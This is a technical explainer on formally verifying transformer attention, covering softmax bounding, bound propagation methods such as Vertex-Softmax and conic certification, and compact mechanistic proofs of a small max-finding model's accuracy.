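# Is softmax attention necessary? Attention design and the formal verification of transformers

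## How softmax attention works and what it means to verify a transformer

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or patches of an image. Nearly all large language models are transformers. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and updates these vectors layer by layer. Most operations in a layer treat each token separately. Attention is the operation that moves information between tokens, and in almost every transformer it uses softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive numbers that sum to one.

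Verification means proving mathematically that a trained model has a stated property for every input in a stated set. Attention is among the hardest parts of a transformer to prove anything about. Some researchers keep softmax and look for better ways to bound it. Others replace it with hard, sparsemax, distance-based, ReLU, sigmoid, bilinear or linear attention, or with small symbolic programs. These replacements raise the questions of whether a transformer needs softmax to be capable and whether removing it makes stronger proofs possible. A replacement might preserve the model's capability without making the proofs any stronger.

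### One attention head, step by step

Each layer contains several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is still a common test case, has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each head first multiplies every token's vector by each of three matrices whose entries were set during training. This gives three new vectors per token: a query, which represents the information to look for; a key, which is matched against queries; and a value, which holds the information to pass on. In GPT-2 small, the token vectors have 768 entries, and the queries, keys and values have 64 each.

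To update one token, the head compares that token's query with the key of every token it may attend to. In a model that writes text from left to right, these are the token itself and all earlier ones. In an encoder, a model that reads the whole text at once, they are all the tokens. The comparison is a dot product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Dividing by the square root of the key's length *d* keeps the numbers moderate. For a query *q* and the key *k*ⱼ of token *j*, the result is the score

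$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Softmax turns the scores into attention weights. It raises the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum over all *n* tokens:

$$a_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The head's output is the weighted sum of the values:

$$y = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_n v_n$$

For example, the query (1, 1, 0, 0) has dot products 2, 1 and 0 with the keys (1, 1, 0, 0), (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The head divides these by 2, the square root of the number of entries in each key, to get the scores 1, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials of the scores are about 2.72, 1.65 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 5.37, gives weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. If the tokens' values are the single numbers 4, 2 and 0, the output is their weighted sum, about 2.64. The best match gets the most weight, but no weight is ever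 exactly zero.

Another matrix converts the head's output into a change to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately, and the next layer begins. After the last layer, the model computes one number for each possible answer, such as each possible next token, and outputs the answer with the largest number.

This procedure does not require softmax. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, defines an attention head so that the function from scores to weights can vary, and softmax is the usual choice. A function that gives all the weight to the highest score would also fit this definition. In the example, it would produce weights of (1, 0, 0) and an output of 4.

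### Three operations that are hard to bound

Suppose a verifier has to find out how far the output can move when the input varies within a small region. If a head only multiplied its inputs by constants and added them up, this would be easy, because the extremes of the output would follow directly from the extremes of the inputs. Three operations in a softmax head make the problem harder.

The first obstacle is the query-key product. Both vectors depend on the input, so their product is bilinear. The graph of a bilinear product is a saddle, and no flat plane stays close to a saddle over a wide area. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) identifies these dot products as a challenge that is absent in older kinds of network. The second obstacle is the exponential with its shared denominator. Raising one score lowers all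 the other weights, so every weight depends on every score. The third is the weight-value product, where both factors also vary with the input. *Robustness Verification for Transformers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), which presented the first verifier for transformers, already listed all three obstacles.

Of these operations, only the exponential with its shared denominator belongs to softmax. Replacing softmax leaves the two products, queries by keys and weights by values, unless the new design also removes them. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) makes this point about sparsemax, a piecewise-linear replacement for softmax.

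Researchers disagree about how much of the difficulty comes from softmax. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, call softmax attention the reason why transformers remain harder to verify than simpler networks, because the normalised exponential makes each token's weight depend on every token's score. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that the difficulty comes from the query-key product, and supports this with a proof about a head with only two tokens, one of which supplies the query. Each entry of the two token vectors may vary within its own interval, and the values stay constant. Deciding whether the output of this head can reach a given threshold is NP-hard, which means that a fast general method would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Approximating the output's range is hard too. Once the score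 can vary by between 1.12 and 2, no fast algorithm can always come within 1/200 of that range, unless P = NP.

The construction encodes a known hard graph problem in the query-key product. It relies on only one property of softmax, that the output increases with the score. A replacement that keeps the product and has this property should therefore leave the problem hard. However, Ataei gives a fast method for computing the exact worst case, even with softmax, when the query is fixed and the keys and values vary.

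On its own, softmax also turns small changes in the scores into small changes in the weights. Ataei proves that the total change in the weights is at most half the spread of the changes in the scores. In the running example, suppose the first score rises by 0.1 and the other two fall by 0.1. The spread is 0.2, so the weights can change by at most 0.1 in total, and they change by just under that.

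Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's own main theorem is consistent with this. When each score has its own interval and the values are constant, they find the exact extreme of the output by sorting the values and checking one more candidate than there are tokens. Their practical complaint is still reasonable, because verifiers had been using looser bounds on softmax than necessary. On the theoretical question, Ataei's argument is stronger, though NP-hardness concerns the worst instances, which trained models need not resemble. The hardness proof also assumes that each entry varies within its own interval. If the token vectors vary within balls instead, it is not known how hard the general problem is.

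Layer normalisation, which happens outside the attention head, is another obstacle to verification. It subtracts the average of a token's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and rescales the result. This keeps training stable, but it adds a square root and a division by a quantity that depends on the input, and both remain even if the attention function is changed.

### What a verifier proves

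To prove that a network has a property, we must first state the property exactly. Bollig observes that nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would hardly need a neural network. Other properties are easier to state, such as that small changes to a picture don't change its classification, that a loan decision doesn't depend on the applicant's gender, or that a small network agrees with a large one on a given set of inputs.

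A verifier is a program that takes a model, a set of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the set. The proof, or the proved bound, is a certificate. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. It is complete if it always either proves the property or returns a counterexample, an input in the set for which the property fails. Some verifiers use an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints has a solution. The solver searches for a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds.

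A complete verification algorithm, one that always reaches the right answer, exists for networks built on ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, but the problem is NP-complete even for a basic robustness property. The query-key product is what makes good bounds hard to compute, but the exponential matters more for complete methods than it does in Ataei's analysis. With multiplication alone, such questions remain decidable, as Alfred Tarski showed for the arithmetic of real numbers, although the known methods are very slow. Once a network may also use the common activation functions built from exponentials, Bollig explains, the general question becomes equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem. That problem was still open when the lecture notes appeared in April 2026, so it was not known whether a complete algorithm exists for such networks.

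Most verifiers for softmax transformers give up completeness and use a relaxation, which replaces a difficult function with simpler upper and lower bounds. If each score in the running example can move by up to 0.1 in either direction, the first weight lies between 0.457 and 0.556, and the second between 0.266 and 0.351. A crude relaxation keeps these ranges but ignores how the weights depend on each other. Its upper bound on the output is 4 × 0.556 + 2 × 0.351, or about 2.93. The true maximum is 2.78, because the two weights cannot reach their maximums at the same time.

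The bound is sound and proves that the output stays below 3, but it is too loose to prove that the output stays below 2.8, which is also true. Liu and colleagues call this kind of failure a false alarm. Errors from relaxation carry over from layer to layer, so a bound that is slightly loose in one head can become useless by the end of a deep network.

Researchers usually report a certified rate, the share of test inputs for which the verifier succeeds. A low rate may mean that the model is fragile or only that the relaxation is loose, and the rate alone doesn't show which. The denominator can also vary, as in Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, who calculate some rates over correctly classified images only and others over all images tested. Their soundness theorems, like Somani's proofs, apply to exact arithmetic, so they don't directly cover a deployed model, which rounds its numbers at every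 step.

### Four kinds of guarantee

Verification of transformers began with robustness around one input. Given an input and a radius, the verifier proves that no change smaller than the radius alters the model's answer. For text, the change usually applies to the vectors that represent chosen words, so the proof covers a synonym only if its vector falls within the radius. Each new input needs a new proof. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a certificate shows only that the answer is stable, so a model may have a strong certificate for an input even when its answer is wrong and its confidence is high.

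A function's Lipschitz constant bounds its sensitivity across all inputs. It is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input, with changes measured here by Euclidean length. If a classifier's Lipschitz constant is at most *L*, and its highest output exceeds the runner-up by a margin *m*, then no input change shorter than *m*/(√2 *L*) can alter the answer. With a margin of 3 and a constant of 2, this safe radius is about 1.06. One run of the model gives the margin, so once *L* is known, certifying a safe radius for an input takes very little computation beyond that run.

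Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the separate layers gives a valid bound on *L*, but usually one that is far too large, which shrinks the safe radius. Brau and colleagues note that networks built from standard layers, except attention layers, always have a finite Lipschitz constant. Even a good bound does not show that the network's answers are correct.

A proof of exact behaviour on a declared domain can address correctness. It shows that the model, or a part extracted from it, gives the required answer on every input in the domain, which is a finite list. In Somani's experiments, one task is to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark. The proof compares only those two marks and ignores any other token the model might have preferred. It does not extend to prompts outside the list, including longer ones. As Somani acknowledges, if the list is small enough, checking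 each input in turn can settle whether the answers are right. The solver contributes more when the property also involves continuous changes to the model's internal vectors, because there are infinitely many of them to check.

A property that covers inputs of every length cannot be checked by listing the inputs. Bollig builds a small transformer by hand that recognises whether a sequence of numbers of any length is sorted. Its heads give all their weight to the highest scores instead of using softmax. A proof about this model does not apply to a trained softmax model or show that training would find such a solution. No method can settle all such questions for all transformers, because the unrestricted architecture can simulate any computer program. Guarantees of this kind depend on finding restricted designs for which the questions become decidable, which Bollig leaves to future research.

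## Certifying softmax attention without changing it

Most verifiers for unmodified softmax transformers prove robustness around one input. The usual method is linear bound propagation, which Shi and colleagues extended to attention in 2020.

### Linear bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is interval arithmetic. The verifier computes lower and upper bounds on every number in the first layer, uses these to bound the second layer, and so on. This ignores how the numbers depend on each other. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, interval arithmetic puts *x* − *x* between −1 and 1, although it is always 0.

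Linear bound propagation keeps some of this dependence. For every number in the network, the verifier finds two linear functions of the previous layer, one that never exceeds the number and one that never falls below it. It then works backwards from the margin of the right answer over a rival, replacing each number with one of its linear bounds. To get a lower bound on the margin, it uses the number's lower bound where the coefficient is positive and its upper bound where the coefficient is negative.

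The result is a linear function of the input, and its minimum is easy to find. Suppose the margin is at least 3*x*₁ − *x*₂ + 0.5, and each input may move by up to 0.1 from the point (1, 2). The function equals 1.5 at that point and can fall by at most 0.1 × (3 + 1) = 0.4. The margin therefore stays at or above 1.1, so the right answer scores higher than this rival for every allowed input.

Multiplying by a fixed matrix is already linear, so it adds no error. The products inside attention do. In GPT-2 small, each score is a sum of 64 products of a query entry *q* and a key entry *k*. Earlier layers supply an interval for each entry, from *q*_L to *q*_U and from *k*_L to *k*_U. Neither *q* − *q*_L nor *k*_U − *k* can be negative, so their product cannot be negative either. Multiplying it out gives

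$$qk \le k_U\,q + q_L\,k - q_L k_U$$

This is a plane that never falls below the product. Starting from *q*_U − *q* and *k* − *k*_L gives a second plane. If both entries lie between −1 and 1, the two upper bounds are *q* − *k* + 1 and *k* − *q* + 1. The first is exact at three corners of the square, but at *q* = 1 and *k* = −1 it gives 3, while the true product is −1. The second is exact at that corner but too high by the same amount at the opposite one. Shi and colleagues always used the first plane. They proved that both planes have the same average error and that no plane has a smaller one.

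Adding up the bounds on the products gives an interval for each score. Over that interval, the graph of the exponential curves upwards, so a straight line between its endpoints lies above it and a tangent lies below it. For a score between −1 and 1, the upper line gives 1.54 at a score of 0, where the true value is 1. Adding up these lines bounds the denominator. To divide by the denominator, the verifier multiplies by its reciprocal, which also curves upwards, so a line and a tangent bound it too. Multiplying the exponential by the reciprocal requires another pair of planes, and so does multiplying the resulting weight by a value.

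The softmax step in this method therefore contains its own product, and bounding that product causes some of the looseness that seems to come from softmax.

Every output of an attention head depends on every token, so tracing all the dependencies backwards is slow. Shi and colleagues carried linear bounds forwards through attention and worked backwards only through the other layers. This reduced the computation in the backward pass by a factor equal to the input length.

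### Tighter bounds on softmax before 2026

Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers*, replaced pairs of linear bounds with zonotopes, which describe a set of possible values as a centre plus error terms that several numbers can share. They also rewrote the first attention weight as

$$a_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{s_2 - s_1} + \dots + e^{s_n - s_1}}$$

This form avoids multiplying an exponential by a reciprocal. Their verifier also enforced the rule that the weights sum to one, which Shi and colleagues had not used. It ran faster than the earlier verifier, but *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that its verification results were no better.

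Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023) made the next improvement in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*. They found that replacing each step of softmax with a straight line lets errors build up. On synthetic scores, when the weight being bounded was small, the linear upper bound was on average at least ten times looser than a constant bound. They instead kept curved bounds through the whole softmax computation and took a single tangent plane at the end. They also derived bounds from the logarithm of the denominator and proved that the upper bound is always at least as tight as the curved bound from the older decomposition.

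The gains depended heavily on the model. On MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the largest network classified 99% of images correctly. When each pixel could change by about 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the best of the new bounds certified 41.2% of the first 500 test images, compared with 13.0% for the linear bounds. For a transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, the certified rate at a radius of 0.1 rose only from 45.0% to 47.2%.

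### The exact minimum over a box of scores

These methods bound softmax without regard to how the rest of the network uses its output. In May 2026, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi took that use into account and solved the resulting problem exactly, with a method they call Vertex-Softmax.

When the backward pass reaches a head with *K* tokens, the verifier has an interval for each score, from ℓ*ⱼ* to *u*ⱼ. It also has a coefficient *c*ⱼ for each token, which gives the contribution to the margin per unit of attention paid to that token. The task is to find the smallest possible total contribution:

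$$\min_{\ell_j \le s_j \le u_j} \; \frac{c_1 e^{s_1} + \dots + c_K e^{s_K}}{e^{s_1} + \dots + e^{s_K}}$$

The fraction is a weighted average of the coefficients. If only the score of token *i* changes, raising it gives more weight to *c*ᵢ. This lowers the average if *c*ᵢ is below the weighted average of the other coefficients and raises it if *c*ᵢ is above. The average of the other coefficients does not depend on the score of token *i*, so the direction is the same across the whole interval, and one end of the interval gives a value at least as low as any point inside it. Repeating the argument for each token shows that some corner of the box, with every score at one of its two limits, gives the minimum.

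A box with *K* scores has 2*ᴷ* corners, which is too many to check. But at the minimum, every token whose coefficient is below the minimum value must have its highest score, and every token whose coefficient is above it must have its lowest. Sorting the tokens by coefficient therefore puts those with their highest scores first. The minimum value is not known in advance, so the algorithm tries all *K* + 1 possible cut-offs, from no tokens at their highest scores to all of them. For 49 tokens, this means evaluating 50 candidates instead of more than 500 trillion corners. Running totals make each candidate quick to evaluate, so sorting takes up most of the computation.

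Suppose three tokens have coefficients 0, 1 and 3, and each score can range from −1 to 1. With every score at −1, the weights are equal and the weighted average of the coefficients is 1.33. Raising only the first score to 1 gives the minimum, 0.43. Raising the first two gives 0.66, and raising all three gives 1.33 again, because adding the same amount to every score does not change the softmax weights.

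Less careful methods give weaker bounds on the same example. Each attention weight can range from 0.063 to 0.787. Using only these ranges, with the second and third weights at their minimum, gives a lower bound of 0.063 × 1 + 0.063 × 3, or about 0.25. Also requiring the weights to sum to one raises the bound to 0.34. If the rest of the network added a fixed −0.4 to the margin, only the exact bound would prove that the margin stays positive.

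In a real head the coefficients also vary because they depend on the tokens' values, so the verifier uses a lower bound for each one. This is sound because attention weights are never negative, and replacing a coefficient with a smaller one can therefore only lower the average.

### Results on small image models

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi built this method into CROWN, a standard program for linear bound propagation, and called the result Vertex-CROWN. Their first tests used small attention models that treat patches of an MNIST image as tokens and apply a linear classifier after the attention. Each pixel could change by up to the stated amount on a scale from 0 to 1.

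With 16 tokens and only the digits 0 and 1 to classify, the certified rate at a perturbation of 0.03 rose from 20.3% to 77.8%. With 49 tokens, it rose from 46.5% to 92.5%. These rates are percentages of correctly classified test images, up to 1,000 for each of three trained models with 16 tokens and up to 500 for each of two with 49 tokens.

The gains were much smaller in absolute terms when the model had to recognise all ten digits. The certified share of correctly classified images rose from 0.1% to 1.2% at 0.03 and from 3.3% to 12.9% at 0.02, with up to 500 images for each of three models. The models classified 87.5% of test images correctly.

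The researchers also tested a full transformer block on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small images of clothing. The block had token vectors of 32 entries, four heads, and a feed-forward network of width 64. For each image and rival class, they used the better of the CROWN and Vertex-CROWN bounds. At a perturbation of 0.02, this raised the certified rate from 5.6% to 14.0%. The rate is measured over the first 100 test images for each of five trained models, and misclassified images count as failures. The models classified 70.8% of those images correctly, so the verifier certified about a fifth of the correctly classified images. For a smaller block, with token vectors of 16 entries and two heads, the certified rate rose from 9.6% to 25.2%.

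The program α-CROWN instead improves the existing linear bounds by optimising the slopes of the lines for each input. On one set of 24 small synthetic heads, Vertex-CROWN certified 62.5% and α-CROWN certified 50%, and Vertex-CROWN was more than 40 times faster. On a residual attention block at a perturbation of 0.03, however, α-CROWN certified 41.0% and Vertex-CROWN 33.7%. The exact softmax bound helps most when softmax is the main source of error, and in that block other operations seem to have contributed more.

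### What the score intervals leave out

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also proved that no method using only the coefficients and the score intervals can improve on their bound. The proof is that a sound lower bound must hold at every point of the box, including the corner where the minimum occurs, so it cannot exceed the minimum.

Any further improvement must use information that the intervals omit, such as the correlation between scores. Suppose that, in the example with coefficients 0, 1 and 3, every permitted change to the input moves all three scores up or down by the same amount. The weights then stay equal and the true output is always 1.33. Each interval still runs from −1 to 1, so the best lower bound from the intervals alone remains 0.43.

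The intervals also omit the link between a token's score and its value. Ataei constructs a head in which one token's value falls as its score rises. A bound that treats the two separately has to combine the token's highest value with its highest score, although no input produces both. The resulting error shrinks only in proportion to the radius, as does the output's range, so the bound is off by a fixed fraction of that range however small the radius is.

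Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi measured where bounds lose precision on very small attention heads. In one single-row example, solving softmax exactly tightened the bound by 0.048 compared with the method of Wei and colleagues, leaving an error of 0.205. Separate bounds on the values caused 0.157 of that error, and treating the scores as independent caused the rest. In another example, the largest loss, 0.625, came from a ReLU layer after the attention.

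### Better planes for the products

Also in May 2026, Liu and colleagues improved the bounds on the products but left the treatment of softmax unchanged. For entries between −1 and 1, the two upper bounds on a product are *q* − *k* + 1 and *k* − *q* + 1. The smaller of the two is a much tighter bound than either alone, but it is not linear because it has a crease along *q* = *k*. Keeping both bounds for every product would make the number of cases grow exponentially through the network.

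Their solution uses the fact that the smaller of two numbers *A* and *B* equals *A* − ReLU(*A* − *B*). Researchers have studied linear bounds for ReLU for years. A standard lower bound for ReLU(*x*) is α*x*, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. Substituting it gives

$$qk \le (1-\alpha)\,A + \alpha\,B$$

where *A* and *B* are the two planes. Setting α to 0 recovers the bound that Shi and colleagues used. Liu and colleagues offer a fast version, which sets each α to 0 or 1 by a simple rule, and a slow version, which adjusts all the α values together by gradient descent until the margin becomes positive or the time runs out. Every choice of α is sound, so a poor choice wastes time but cannot certify anything false.

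Huang and colleagues had published the same family of planes in January 2026. They reached it by noticing that any mixture of the two planes has the same average error as each plane alone. So no mixture is best in general, and the choice depends on the property to be proved. They also tried tangent planes to a curved bound, but the mixtures did better in most tests.

Both teams measured the largest radius they could certify when one word's vector changes in a sentiment classifier. In Huang and colleagues' three-layer models, the average radius for changes measured by Euclidean length rose by about 9% on Yelp reviews and 3% on film reviews. The mixtures gave the largest radius in 58 of 60 cases on Yelp and 44 of 50 on film reviews. Liu and colleagues ran 1,400 tasks on ten models. Their new bounds were about as good as the old ones or slightly better with one layer, and with six layers the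 slow version certified radii up to 3.6 times as large. That figure comes from the best cases, so it is not comparable with Huang and colleagues' averages. In both studies, the advantage over the old bounds was larger in deeper models.

Adjusting α cannot close every gap between the bounds and the true product. When *q* and *k* are both 0, the product is 0, but both planes equal 1 and so does every mixture of them. Ataei proves more generally that any method that bounds operations one at a time with linear functions has to allow for the worst case of each operation separately, even when no single input produces all of them. For a single layer of operations, no choice of slopes removes the resulting looseness. In layer normalisation, bounding each squared entry separately overstates the second-order change in the variance by a factor of 767 for GPT-2 small.

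### Bounding a whole head at once

Ataei's own method, from November 2026, bounds all the operations in a head together. It assigns a variable to each product of a query and a key or of a weight and a value, and puts these variables in one matrix. A matrix that comes from a real input satisfies many constraints. The method drops those that make the problem intractable but keeps the requirement that the matrix be positive semidefinite. Among other things, this requirement uses the variables for *x*² and *y*² to limit the size of the variable for *xy*, so the products can't all take their worst values independently.

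Softmax is easier to handle in this formulation. Conic programming, a kind of optimisation with reliable solvers, can represent the lower bound on an exponential exactly, but the upper bound still has to be a straight line. Ataei proves that the error of the final bound shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius cuts the error to about a quarter. He also proves that this method cannot do better in general.

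Ataei tested the method on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, using five short prompts. Each layer-normalised token vector that a head reads could move by up to a set fraction of its length, called the radius. He measured the gap between each bound and the worst output found by search, as a percentage of the range over which the output can move. At a radius of 0.1%, the median gap was 0.9% for the conic method and 8.3% for CROWN. At 1%, it was 9.8% for the conic method and 217% for CROWN, which means that CROWN's bound overshot the worst output found by more than twice that range. The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 cases.

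With five tokens, the better bounds took a median of 22 seconds to compute, compared with about 0.02 seconds or less for CROWN. They also became less accurate as the radius grew, though dividing the range of possible scores and solving a smaller problem for each part helped. On one prompt at the 1% radius, solving up to 24 of these problems per head reduced the median gap from 8.7% to 2.0%.

Ataei's fast exact method for a fixed query rests on a rearrangement of the softmax fraction. Let *h*ⱼ be the value of token *j* in the direction of interest. The head's output exceeds a threshold λ exactly when

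$$e^{s_1}(h_1 - \lambda) + \dots + e^{s_n}(h_n - \lambda) > 0$$

With a fixed query, each term depends on only one token, so the algorithm can maximise the terms separately, add them up, and search for the λ at which the total reaches zero. On GPT-2 small, this took a median of 0.13 seconds per case. The same approach handles lists of permitted word substitutions, even when the query's own word can change, because the algorithm can try each candidate for that word. For one head, this gives an exact answer about actual words, whereas a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

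### The largest models certified

| Work | Largest softmax model | What may change | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One block, width 32, 4 heads | Every pixel of a small image | About 1 second per image |
| Huang and colleagues | 3 layers, width 256, 4 heads | One or two word vectors | Up to 100 seconds per radius tested |
| Liu and colleagues | 6 layers, width 512, 8 heads | One word vector | About 16 minutes per task on film reviews |
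| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small, up to 13 tokens | Every token vector the head reads | About 6 minutes per head at 13 tokens |

The times come from different hardware and tasks, so they indicate only the order of magnitude. Liu and colleagues also certified TinyBERT, a compact pretrained language model with four layers and 12 heads, against changes to one word.

Liu and colleagues left the division by the standard deviation out of layer normalisation in their six-layer models. The image models of Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi have a single block and no layer normalisation. Ataei applies the changes after layer normalisation, so his certificates do not cover that step either. None of the four certifies a complete language model that writes text, and GPT-2 small is tiny by 2026 standards.

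### Softmax or the products

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi blame softmax, while Liu and colleagues stress the dot products. Each team improved the step it considered most important, and both got better certificates, so we cannot tell from their main results which step matters more.

Liu and colleagues ran one direct comparison, on a three-layer film-review model at a fixed radius. Adding the softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues improved the certified margin by an average of 1.18%, adding their own product bounds improved it by 0.46%, and adding both improved it by 1.61%. The softmax bounds helped more, but the comparison measures only the gains from two particular repairs, not how much error remains in each step, and mixtures of planes leave the error at the centre of each product unchanged.

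Ataei's measurements on GPT-2 small are more informative, because they show the effect of making the query-key product harder to bound while softmax stays the same. At the 1% radius, CROWN's median gap was 11% with the query fixed and 217% when the query could vary. Part of the difference is that the scores can vary over a range about 2.4 times as wide when the query varies. But doubling the radius with a fixed query, which widens the range by a similar amount, raised the gap only to 26%. Most of the increase must therefore come from the varying query and its products with the keys. Loose bounds on those products also widen the score intervals that enter softmax, which loosens the bounds on softmax itself.

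Other operations in a transformer block matter too. Ataei estimated which operations make bound propagation lose accuracy on the curved part of a GPT-2 block's response to a small change in one token. If softmax counts as a single operation, the weight-value products and the feed-forward network's activation function together account for 79% to 92% of the predicted loss of accuracy. Softmax, the query-key products and layer normalisation account for the rest. These figures apply to very small changes, where the response is nearly quadratic, and the shares may differ for larger changes.

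The evidence fits the complexity results better than the claim about softmax. Verifiers did lose accuracy by bounding softmax crudely, and on some image models this was the main reason they failed. Vertex-Softmax removes that loss as far as score intervals allow and adds almost no running time. In a test on a full MNIST block, the sorting step took about 0.02% of the total. The remaining error comes mostly from the products and from the layers around the attention. Replacing softmax would not remove that error by itself, but it could make the problem suitable for a complete solver, as sparsemax does for small models.

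## Proving the accuracy of small softmax models from their mechanism

Linear bound propagation needs no knowledge of how a model solves its task, and it certifies the region around one input at a time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead worked out the algorithm that a small trained softmax transformer uses, then used that knowledge to shorten a proof about its accuracy over all possible inputs. Mechanistic interpretability aims to recover such algorithms from a network's weights.

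### A model that finds the largest number

The task is to output the largest of *K* whole numbers between 0 and 63. In the main experiments *K* is 4, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs. Each model has one layer with one attention head, token vectors of 32 entries, and no feed-forward network or layer normalisation. Gross and colleagues trained 151 models from different random starting points, each on fewer than 2.5% of the inputs. The models' average accuracy is 99.92%.

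A model this simple splits into three parts. The query-key circuit is a 64-by-64 table of scores, one for each pairing of the last number in the input with a number the head may attend to. The output-value circuit is a second table, which shows how attending to each number changes the logits, the values the model computes for each possible answer. The direct path lets the last number affect the logits without going through the head. The full description also includes small corrections for position.

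The two tables show the algorithm. A number's attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up and hardly depends on the last number in the input. Because softmax exponentiates the scores, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. The output-value circuit then copies the attended number by raising its logit more than any other. Copying fails for numbers below about 7, but the maximum is that small in only about 0.014% of inputs. Position and the direct path contribute very little.

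### From brute force to a cubic proof

The goal is to prove that the model's accuracy on uniformly random inputs is at least some number *b*. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain computation on the weights never gives a result above the true accuracy, and the second is a record of running that computation on one model. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in that record.

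The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. This gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Each additional number in the input multiplies the count of possible inputs by 64.

A shorter proof follows from the form of the softmax average. Fix the last number and the maximum, and pick one wrong answer. Let *d*ⱼ be the amount by which attending to token *j* favours the wrong answer over the right one, and let *d*₀ be the same quantity for the direct path. Leaving position aside, the right answer beats the wrong one exactly when

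$$e^{s_1}(d_1 + d_0) + \dots + e^{s_K}(d_K + d_0) < 0$$

As in Ataei's method for a fixed query, each term depends on only one token. In the worst case, therefore, all the remaining numbers are copies of whichever has the largest term. If the model is right on (3, 3, 50, 7) and (10, 10, 50, 7), it is also right on (3, 10, 50, 7).

It is therefore enough to check inputs with at most three distinct numbers: the maximum, the last number and one other. The number of such combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is why the proof is called cubic. To save more work, the proof assumes the worst order of the numbers. It takes about 2²⁵ (34 million) operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

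The advantage grows with the length of the input. For *K* = 20, brute force would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, too many for any computer. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and proves an average accuracy of 88.4%. It proves 94.1% for *K* = 5 and 91.4% for *K* = 10. Unlike robustness certificates, these results concern correct answers across the whole input space.

### Using the mechanism to go below cubic cost

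The cubic proof uses little more than the model's architecture. Gross and colleagues had to use the model's algorithm to avoid checking every combination of three numbers.

In the model examined most closely, full attention to the maximum usually puts the right logit at least 7 ahead of any other. Full attention to a different number can favour a wrong answer by about 43. If that number is one below the maximum, its smaller softmax weight reduces the 43 to about 13, which can still outweigh the 7. If it is three below, the 43 falls to about 1.1. This steep exponential drop makes linear bounds harder to use, but it lets the proof assume the worst about all sufficiently small numbers without weakening the accuracy bound much. The proof counts an input as wrong if another number is too close to the maximum, which applies to about 6.9% of inputs for this model.

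When two parts of the model share a variable, bounding them separately gives a looser bound, as with *x* − *x* in interval arithmetic. Moving the average behaviour of one part into the other makes the shared variable take the same value in both, so only the small deviations have to be bounded separately. This raises the proved accuracy from 34.9% to 70.2%, and the proof still takes about 2²¹ operations.

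The next reduction in computation comes from the query-key table, a product of four matrices: the embeddings of the last token, the query matrix, the key matrix and the embeddings of the attended tokens. Multiplying them out takes a lot of computation. Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each formed from one column and one row, and gives the strength of each pattern. In the query-key table, the strongest pattern has a strength of about 7,800 and the next about 13. The strongest pattern corresponds to the rule that larger numbers get higher scores. The proof computes the strong patterns exactly, treats the rest as noise and needs only an upper bound on that noise.

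| Proof | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Subcubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Subcubic, noise bounded after multiplying some matrices | 2²² | 67.5% |
| Subcubic, noise bounded from the separate matrices | 2²¹ | 31.6% |

The last two proofs would save computation only in models larger than these, because the computation they need grows more slowly with the size of the query-key matrices. Gross and colleagues found no comparable shortcut for the output-value circuit, and every subcubic proof still multiplies out that circuit's table in full.

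Shorter proofs gave weaker bounds overall, but the quality of the explanation also mattered. Among proofs of the same kind, bounds were tighter for models in which the strongest query-key pattern dominated more. A bound can therefore measure the quality of an explanation, as *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also describes. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied this test to networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group. The proofs gave good bounds for a large fraction of the networks, and many of those without a bound did not use the proposed mechanism.

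### Why errors compound

The noise in the query-key table is small. In the closely examined model, the noise that remains after removing the strong patterns changes the difference between two scores in the same row by at most 1.85. That is about a quarter of the effect of increasing the number by one, which changes the score by about 7. Both figures are from before division by the square root of 32.

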